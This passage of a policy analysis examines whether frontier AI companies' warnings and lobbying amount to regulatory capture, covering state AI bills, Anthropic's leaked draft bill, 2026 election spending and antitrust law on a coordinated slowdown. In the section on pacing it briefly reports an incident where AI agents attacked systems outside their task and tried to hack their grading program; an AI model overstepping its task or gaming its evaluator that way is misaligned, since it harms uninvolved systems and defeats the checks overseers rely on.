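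Older studies of American workplace and environmental rules also found that the rules burdened small firms more than large ones. Two economists, Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas, concluded that regulation had become a "predatory device". Carpenter and Moss reject this conclusion because an uneven burden doesn't show who wanted it. They make the same argument about cotton dust rules, which large textile firms stopped opposing once they had paid to comply. The firms may have wanted to keep newcomers out, but the rules may also have survived because the public liked them or because American laws are hard to change.

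### How AI companies influence the rules

Politicians who know little about AI need advice, and the people who know most often work for AI companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this imbalance of knowledge, along with fast innovation and concentrated resources, makes AI especially prone to regulatory capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture needn't involve corruption, and that AI companies aren't the only ones who might capture an AI regulator. Lawyers, universities and healthcare companies could use safety rules to protect their businesses by keeping AI out of their markets.

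Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts in early 2024 what regulatory capture would look like. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, for example by steering officials towards particular problems. Experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews. Most of the experts feared that companies would use this influence to get weak rules or none. Only three discussed using AI rules against competitors, and two of them doubted that companies were doing so. Most of the experts thought that American AI policy had not yet been captured.

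One of the doubters argued that AI developers had no market to protect because their products were not yet commercially successful. That argument no longer holds, since Anthropic alone takes in tens of billions of dollars a year. Another expert, a former congressional staffer, described a tactic that is still plausible. A large company can ask lawmakers to require what it already does, so that it pays almost nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. A company could do this without exaggerating any danger, as long as it had started its safety work early.

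Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, for signs of regulatory capture. They listed 27 methods, from lobbying to ignoring existing laws, and found 249 instances. They also identified 11 recurring arguments that people used to justify such conduct. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15%. Extinction warnings were not among the 11, although some of the Reuters articles dated from around the UK's AI summit in late 2023, when such warnings were prominent.

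This is weak evidence against the idea that extinction is the industry's favourite political argument. Most of the 11 arguments are reasons to avoid or delay regulation, and readers looking for capture may not think to include a warning that leads to more regulation. The judgements were also difficult. Before discussing their differences, the two people who read each article chose exactly the same methods in only 21 of the 100 cases and had none in common in 35. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure whether any of these methods changed a law.

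Both studies suggest that AI companies more often seek weaker rules than stricter ones. A likely reason, according to Carpenter and Moss, is that an industry can unite behind lower costs, whereas a barrier to entry helps some of its members and hurts others. A single company could still seek stricter rules.

### David Sacks against Anthropic

Sacks made that charge in October 2025, when he was still advising President Trump. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and he blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that SB 53, which the company had supported, exempted developers with revenues below $500 million.

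The argument resumed in August 2026, when Amodei defended Anthropic on X against criticism from the investor Gavin Baker. Kahn reports that Amodei wrote that people outside Silicon Valley tend to see regulation as a check on corporate power, and that whether it is one depends on what the rules contain. He again pointed to exemptions for smaller companies, and he wanted "rules of the road" that would allow open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. Sacks replied that a licensing agency would keep models waiting for approval and leave the United States behind China, which would not accept the same limits.

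Kahn sides mostly with Amodei. He repeats Stuart Russell's joke that a sandwich shop in San Francisco has to obey more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic, and points out that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because diners would hardly notice if compliance costs closed one restaurant in a hundred, but losing one of the few companies that build the most capable AI models would matter. Kahn is more convincing on China, which already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

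Sacks's charge is weak when judged by the laws in force. He says that only Anthropic could easily comply with the rules it wants, but a compliance cost that is trivial for Anthropic would also be trivial for Google. A rule would favour Anthropic over its largest rivals only if it rewarded something Anthropic has and they lack, such as an established safety programme. The former staffer's tactic could work this way, though Google and OpenAI can afford to hire safety researchers. The exemptions in California and New York also protect the start-ups that Sacks says he is worried about.

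His objection to a licensing agency is stronger, because delay hurts a start-up more than a large company, and a revenue exemption doesn't help a start-up that must still wait for approval. He is objecting to a possible future law, though, and Amodei could answer much of the objection by specifying which models would need approval and how long a regulator could take. Open-weight developers have the most reason to insist on those details, because "room for open-weights models" could mean anything from a short list of banned uses to a test that no downloadable model can pass.

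## What AI companies have asked lawmakers for

A company's letters, testimony and draft bills are better evidence of its aims than a critic's guess at its motives. The companies that warn of extinction mostly haven't pressed for strict laws that smaller rivals can't meet. OpenAI asked for a licensing requirement in 2023 and argued against one two years later. Anthropic has usually backed light duties with exemptions for small companies, and Google and Meta have fought binding rules outright. This counts against the idea that the warnings are a bid for licensing rules that would protect these companies from competition. It fits better with the suspicion that companies warn of disaster so that lawmakers will let them write mild rules themselves.

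### Altman in Washington and Brussels

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement appeared with his signature, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. He also proposed outside audits and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape human control. He added that the rules should not burden small companies and open-source developers. Even so, his request fits the accusation better than most requests by frontier AI companies, because a licence is the rule most likely to keep newcomers out.

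In Europe, by contrast, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", a label that brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight under the AI Act. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in June 2023 that OpenAI had made this argument in a paper it sent to European officials in September 2022, while they were negotiating the Act. Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might have to leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat two days later.

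The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can want licences for powerful future models and light duties for those already on sale. But a company seeking a barrier to entry should have welcomed the European duties, which it could afford more easily than a start-up could.

In May 2025 Altman dropped his request for an American licence as well. He told another Senate committee that making companies get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous". OpenAI had far more business to protect by then than in 2023, so if he had wanted the licence to keep competitors out, he had more reason to support it in 2025. A cynic could answer that the 2023 proposal was good publicity and that Altman risked nothing by making it, because it was never likely to become law. But in that case it was not a serious attempt to keep competitors out.

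### California, New York and the states that followed

SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risks, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued in a letter to state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Elon Musk, who ran xAI and had warned about AI for a decade, supported the bill.

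Amodei described Anthropic's part in a post on X in December 2026. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, includes the full text in translation. By his account, every large company loathed the bill, and Anthropic concluded that it would almost certainly fail unless at least one of them agreed to stay neutral. He says he spent hours a day on it for several weeks, sounded out the other companies and wrote most of a letter proposing amendments. He also read public choice theory, which studies the self-interest of politicians and officials, to see whether the charge of regulatory capture had merit. He decided that capture is real in some industries but that critics misapply the idea to AI. The other companies still found the amended bill too strict. Anthropic sent a cautiously favourable letter, and Amodei phoned Governor Newsom, who vetoed the bill.

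This account comes from one participant, speaking two years later in reply to critics. In June 2026 he had described his feelings about the bill as "mixed". Anthropic's amendments also weakened the bill. Lawmakers adopted one that removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a disaster had happened. Still, it is fairly clear that the biggest companies wanted to stop the bill and Anthropic wanted a milder one.

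In 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53, the narrower law that California did pass. Amodei says the company had earlier drafted something stronger, and that the bill's author made concessions so that another large AI company, which he doesn't name, would stay neutral. That August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had already signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

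Anthropic already had the kind of safety plan that SB 53 requires large developers to publish, so its support for the bill fits the former congressional staffer's tactic of asking lawmakers to require what a company already does. But OpenAI and Google had published similar plans, so Anthropic gained little advantage over them.

Anthropic also supported New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act when the governor signed it, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was by then funding a political group that had set out to defeat one of the Act's sponsors.

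The companies split more sharply in Massachusetts. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a proposal there to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Amodei lists Massachusetts among the states where Anthropic has pushed for bills stronger than SB 53. Three evaluations a year would cost much more than publishing a plan, so Anthropic's position here fits the accusation more closely. But the rivals the rule would bind include Google and OpenAI, which can easily pay.

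According to Amodei, one California bill failed because no large company would stay neutral on it, and lawmakers softened the next bill to get one to do so. If he is right, companies had a great deal of political power and used it to resist a safety rule. That is the most troubling part of the story, and it has little to do with extinction warnings.

### One federal rule instead of many

Federal pre-emption means a law passed by Congress overrides state laws on the same subject. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a voluntary federal framework that would relieve companies of state AI rules. Congress then considered a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Amodei attacked the ban in the *New York Times*, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that in June 2026 congressional staff drafting AI legislation took an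 industry-funded trip to meet Google, Nvidia and others lobbying for pre-emption.

Pre-empting state AI laws without federal rules to replace them is nearly the opposite of licensing. It helps any developer that would otherwise have to obey the state laws. In California and New York it helps large developers most, because the main duties there fall on them. Carpenter and Moss would call pre-emption corrosive capture if the industry secured it against the public interest. Its supporters cite innovation and competition with China. Fear of extinction hinders them, because it gives voters a reason to want state laws kept until Congress passes something as strong.

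Amodei says that Anthropic spent a lot of money and effort fighting several attempts at pre-emption in 2025 and 2026, and that this is partly why some officials have been hostile to the company. But Anthropic's own June 2026 policy framework included a narrow form of pre-emption, and its draft bill that autumn included a broad one.

### What Amodei asked for in June 2026

Until the middle of 2026, Anthropic's main request was transparency. Developers would publish their safety procedures and test results, and lawmakers could use that evidence to write stricter rules later. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, declared that stage over. He proposed that Congress regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft:

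- Models above a compute threshold would undergo compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, with safeguards against political favouritism.
- A government agency could do the testing, or private organisations that the government had authorised and inspected.
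- Developers would have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

This is the closest Anthropic has come to asking for licensing. The threshold would exempt most start-ups, but waiting for test results would hurt Anthropic less than a newcomer trying to match its models. Amodei says Anthropic was the first large AI company to support tests that could stop a release, and that it did so without being pressed.

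Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei asks for things that would cost AI companies money. If automation permanently reduces the demand for workers, he would consider a basic income, with taxes on "relevant companies" as one possible way to pay for it. But he also wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Of all his requests, this one would most clearly hold back competitors. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and slowing them would help every American company that sells access to closed models. His argument for the controls is mostly military, however. He fears that an autocracy with a lead of a few years in AI could overpower its rivals, which is a different warning from extinction.

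### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 AI companies made voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration calls all AI "super intelligence". Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. A new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, first met in October. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it ordered a study of the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

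A voluntary accord can't keep start-ups out of the market because it doesn't bind companies that haven't signed. It could still help the signatories by giving Congress an excuse to regulate less. The signatories also hire their own auditors. But Meta and Nvidia signed too, although their chief executives have long played down the danger, so companies evidently didn't need to warn of extinction to take part.

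### The draft bill that leaked

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they assessed could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

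The draft angered supporters of regulation most. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. Both bills require outside evaluation, but under Anthropic's, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

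To stop a model, the department would have to make its own case in federal court. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, but would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill doesn't require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale. The bill would also override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER's on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

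Anthropic defended the draft as a translation of its June framework into legal language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft left out some of what the company eventually wants. Mowshowitz replied that circulating a bill shows lawmakers what a company will settle for. Cimino also conceded that the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

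In December, Amodei went further and wrote that the text should never have looked like a complete bill, that its pre-emption clause was too broad and that he hadn't read it himself. But he defended the role of the courts. He argued that an agency that can block models as it pleases may grow careless and approve too much, whereas one that must justify its decisions to a judge has to be rigorous. That is a reasonable argument for court review, but it doesn't explain why the judge should hear about only one side's losses.

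He also insisted that Anthropic asks for the same things in private as in public, which is hard to reconcile with the company's draft bill. In June he wanted the government to authorise and inspect private evaluators, but the draft, four months later, let them certify themselves. His June proposal kept models off the market unless they met high safety standards, whereas the draft required the government to prove an imminent disaster.

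The draft would still have been a poor tool for shutting out competitors, because Google and OpenAI would have had the same protection from the Commerce Department as Anthropic. Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from an erratic administration, which is plausible after the federal boycott and the export controls earlier in 2026. Whatever Anthropic's motive, the draft would have moved power from the government to the developers it was supposed to restrain.

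| Measure | Company positions | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| US licensing agency, 2023 | OpenAI proposed it, then opposed approval before release in 2025 | Established developers |
| EU AI Act | OpenAI wanted general-purpose models outside the high-risk class | All makers of such models |
| SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed; Anthropic sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Large developers, from the veto |
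| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic supported; OpenAI wanted other agreements to count as compliance | Small developers, and large ones with safety plans |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Anthropic supported; OpenAI welcomed it on signing | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Ten-year ban on state AI rules, 2025 | Anthropic opposed; OpenAI had asked for relief from state rules | Developers facing state duties |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic proposed testing and power to block releases | The public if the tests work; companies that can afford delay |
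| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to audits | The signatories |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Anthropic circulated it, then promised changes | All frontier developers |

### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI industry's election spending. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules, while Public First wanted stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI groups spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), which uses a different tracker, puts the total at $72.3 million by 6 November. Of that, $27.9 million came from opponents of strict regulation and $44.4 million from groups that favour more regulation. Some of the latter care more about jobs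 and corporate power than about extinction.

| Group | Main backers | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Won mainly in safe seats and lost its most competitive races |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to a linked non-profit), Amodei ($1 million) | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
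| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers and unions of teachers and professors | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign and a colleague | All six candidates it opposed lost |

The most expensive contest was the June primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and has since called for aggressive federal regulation.

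Leading the Future started in 2025 with about $100 million, but Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff protested. An adviser to another backer, the investor Ron Conway, said Conway regretted donating. Hashim and Irwin report that the network had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October, including $200,000 to support a congressman who had co-sponsored an "AI Kill Switch Act". Its largest expense in the general election was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican who lost South Carolina's Senate race. Gage counts two more defeats, in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina.

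None of this proves that voters chose safety over industry. Democrats won both houses easily, so a group that mostly opposed Republicans was bound to look successful. Public First's results split by party, which suggests that the swing to Democrats mattered more than the money. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but more people named the cost of living and government corruption. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote, though the count doesn't separate the two industries.

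The totals suggest that the safety side has some power. Anthropic, a frontier AI company, has become one of the biggest funders of the movement to regulate such companies. It stipulated that its gifts to the non-profit could not pay for elections, but a gift that covers a group's other costs frees other donors' money for campaigns.

However, Public First has supported candidates that a company seeking weak regulation would not want. In October it gave another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, who had written the bill that Anthropic asked him to weaken. Wiener won a seat in Congress.

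### Who fits which accusation

Only Altman's 2023 testimony and Amodei's June essay offer much support for the licensing version of the accusation. Altman later reversed his position, and within months Anthropic proposed something far weaker to Congress. If the companies had agreed that strict rules would protect them, OpenAI, Google and Meta would have fought for SB 1047.

In the other version of the argument, which assumes less, companies warn that AI is dangerous, officials turn to them for expertise, and the companies propose rules that look serious but require little. Such rules can benefit the companies without hurting small rivals, because they protect the companies from stricter rules and let them keep deciding what to build and when. The draft bill fits this version well. FRONTIER was already before Congress and several states were working on stricter laws when Anthropic offered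 lawmakers a weaker text that would have cancelled some of the laws already passed.

OpenAI's record is more consistent than Anthropic's with the claim that companies warn of extinction to get mild rules. In Brussels, in Sacramento and at the White House, OpenAI asked for lighter duties, voluntary arrangements or credit for promises it had already made. But its leaders played down extinction during much of that period, so they can hardly have relied on fear of it. If the claim were right, the companies that warned most should also have asked for the mildest rules, but Anthropic has warned more than OpenAI and has generally asked for stricter ones.

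A company can also gain power over its rivals without any law. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model called Fable with safeguards that stopped outsiders from using it to develop frontier AI, while Anthropic's own researchers used it for that purpose. Anthropic at first hid the safeguards from users. Transformer quotes a remark from X that actions taken from "sincere safety concern often look exactly like" those that entrench a company's power. That is a fair description of Fable, but it is less true of lobbying, where a company can show concern by asking for a rule that goes against its own interests.

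### Requests that fall short of the warnings

Anthropic's allies in the safety movement think it falls short of that standard. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* made this complaint in January 2026, after Amodei published a long essay on the catastrophes that AI might cause. He expected powerful AI within a year or two, yet he proposed starting with transparency and adding binding rules later. California took almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT to pass SB 53, a fairly light law, so if Amodei's forecast is right, the binding rules would come too late. Transformer warned that such timid proposals make it easy to dismiss him as one more chief executive "crying wolf to shape regulation in his favor".

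Amodei replies that he asks for the most he thinks can pass. He blames safety advocates for pushing too strong a version of SB 1047, which he says helped unite the opponents of regulation, who then shaped the politics of the next two years. He also says disagreements over the details don't always come from commercial interest, because people who train and release models can see how a rule would work in practice and where it would backfire.

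If that is the whole explanation, Anthropic should request stronger rules as they become politically possible. Its requests did grow between 2025 and June 2026, from published safety plans to a power to block releases. But the draft bill was weaker, although Coxon's resignation and a summer of incidents had made strong rules easier to pass. In December, Amodei committed the company to five measures: internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, waiting periods before AI systems help build their successors, and limits on progress when safety tests fail. Federal law would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

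The next Congress may soon test that promise. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects it to pass a bill tougher than FRONTIER within a few months, one that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. Anthropic would then have to decide whether to support an approval rule that could delay its own products, and political infeasibility would be a much weaker excuse for not supporting it.

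## Should rival AI companies be allowed to agree to slow down?

Lawmakers usually set safety rules, but rival companies could also agree on some among themselves. On 12 September 2026, a few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei asked for legal permission to discuss such an agreement. No other extinction warning has led so directly to a request for power, because an agreement among the leading companies could determine how fast AI improves for everyone. It could also make those companies richer, so a leader might make the same request out of fear of disaster or merely to face less competition.

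### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. He wrote that this had made AI advance "drastically faster" since about the summer, and that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The other is what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models), in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

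He thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. Today's models are worth studying, he argued, and an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would not stop training models under his plan. They would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would check that they had. The plan has three steps:

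1. Every frontier AI company takes in embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all.

The antitrust waiver is part of the second step. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a narrow waiver, so that competitors can talk about safety without getting into legal trouble for talking. Governments would only need to permit the talks, not take part in them.

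For the third step, Amodei described several possible agreements, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Getting rival powers to test models before release would be harder, and getting them to accept a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent.

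Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Supporters may see this as the reason companies might actually coordinate, while critics will point out that it would keep the leading companies ahead.

### What the other leaders agreed to

Altman replied within a day. He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, and promised more details. Musk posted only "Dario is right." According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. These endorsements did not specify how much slower AI should advance, who would decide, or what would happen to a company that broke its commitment.

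Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued those companies and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails and do not allege that the safety fears are fake. They say the companies reached their agreement entirely in public, and they treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the legal risk.

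The case looks weak on these facts, because endorsing an idea on social media doesn't set the terms of an agreement, and several weeks of joint work could have been about something other than the pace of AI development. But the case still gives every company's lawyers a reason to tell executives to stop talking.

### Why such an agreement is normally illegal

Competition law is based on the idea that customers do best when sellers compete for them. If all the sellers agree to produce less, prices rise and customers can't switch to a better offer. An agreement to hold back quality harms customers in a similar way, because they get a worse product for their money. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, even though the companies hadn't fixed any prices.

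*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how American law would treat an agreement to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". For most agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harms (the "rule of reason"). But they normally treat agreements to limit output as illegal per se, without considering the companies' justifications. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so courts could treat it the same way.

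Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from them. Few companies would want to test this in court, since a defendant that loses pays three times the damage, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

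Stronger commitments to pause carry more legal risk. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk but also little reason to expect the others to follow. A formal agreement would be more effective but carry much more legal risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would decide when they must pause. A court might still find that this lets one company's failed test limit another company's output.

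### Ways to get permission

The quickest American route is guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. Felstead argued in Lawfare in March 2026 that the agencies could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. Customers and states could still sue despite either kind of reassurance.

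Congress can give firmer protection. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, so the idea predates Amodei's essay. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July bill from the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff that would protect companies sharing information about threats. The bill would let one company warn another about an attack, but it would not obviously let them agree on how fast to build models.

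The EU has a more basic difficulty, because its main competition rule, Article 101, expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development". An agreement can escape the ban if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. Until 2004, companies could notify the Commission of an agreement and ask for an exemption on these grounds. The EU abolished this system because the Commission received so many notifications, most of them harmless, that it had too little time to pursue secret cartels. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify, and face the consequences if they are wrong. Constantin notes that the Commission has since written only one soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors, and it covers sustainability.

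### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to race or slow down. The table gives their annual profits in billions of dollars, with A's first. The numbers are invented.

| | B races | B slows |
|---|---|---|
| A races | 4, 4 | 9, 1 |
| A slows | 1, 9 | 6, 6 |

If B races, A earns 4 by racing and 1 by slowing. If B slows, A earns 9 by racing and 6 by slowing. So A earns more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and each earns 4. If they could make a binding agreement to slow down, each would earn 6. They would spend less on computing and research, and could sell each model for longer before replacing it.

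Now suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both companies race and 4% if both slow down. A joint slowdown then cuts the risk by six percentage points and raises each company's profit by half. An executive who cares only about money would ask for the agreement, and so would one who is deeply worried about extinction. We therefore can't infer Amodei's motive for wanting pacing from the fact that it would be profitable.

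A government could learn more by taking the extra profit away. If it permitted the slowdown but charged each company $3 billion a year, each would keep $3 billion, less than the $4 billion it earns by racing. An executive who cared only about money would refuse, but one who thought the lower risk was worth more than $1 billion a year would still sign. Acceptance would therefore be good evidence of sincerity, though refusal wouldn't prove cynicism, because an honest executive might distrust the government or fear the shareholders.

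The companies might even slow down without an agreement if they play the game every year. Suppose each slows until the other races, then races forever. If a dollar of next year's profit is worth *w* dollars today, slowing forever is worth 6/(1 − *w*), while cheating is worth 9 + 4*w*/(1 − *w*). Slowing is at least as good when *w* is 0.6 or more. Patient companies could therefore keep to a slow pace without discussing it, and Section 1 wouldn't apply, because it requires an agreement.

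But each company would need to be able to tell whether the other was racing, which is difficult when the important work happens in private. Each would also need to expect the competition to continue. If racing for one year might give a company self-improving AI and a permanent lead, the threat of a race next year won't deter it. These problems are why Amodei wants outsiders to verify what companies do. They are also why a pause would need commitments, checks and penalties to work, but Felstead points out that these would also prove an illegal agreement.

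### The cartel objection

Stoller published his essay on 11 September, the day before Amodei's, so he wasn't responding to the request for a waiver. But his description of the market suggests why a truce would appeal to AI companies. He writes that they have raised hundreds of billions of dollars, are probably unprofitable, and compete fiercely with one another and with cheaper Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI had just cut its prices. In the game, these companies are stuck in the top left corner and would like to get to the bottom right. His larger complaint, that the people who build AI should not decide how to govern it, applies even if nobody is trying to raise prices.

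The Chinese models also create a problem for the cartel theory, because if American companies slowed down together to make more money, customers could switch to Chinese competitors that the cartel didn't control. A critic can answer that Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would hold those competitors back. The two requests look more suspicious together than either does alone, although his stated reason for the export controls is military.

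Andrew Ferguson, the Republican who chairs the FTC, is worried about a similar combination. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he said on 15 September that companies asking for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once set off "all of my alarm bells". His reasoning is economically sound. A cartel's high profits normally attract new competitors who undercut it, but regulation can keep them out. How much this applies to AI depends on the regulation, and the American laws passed so far spare most newcomers. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion, but the administration seems to share it. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow one.

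Critics on the left reach much the same conclusion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and argues that companies can hold safety talks without an exemption. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, is less hostile to the companies but also argues that they already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

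These arguments work better for some kinds of cooperation than others. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources, none of which has to limit what companies sell. Companies could probably do much of this under existing law, though Felstead says that fear of a lawsuit may deter them. But a binding limit on the pace of progress would restrict output, even if the companies discussed only safety. Critics therefore have a good case that safety talks don't need a broad exemption, but a joint slowdown could still be illegal.

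### Would enforcing existing law be enough?

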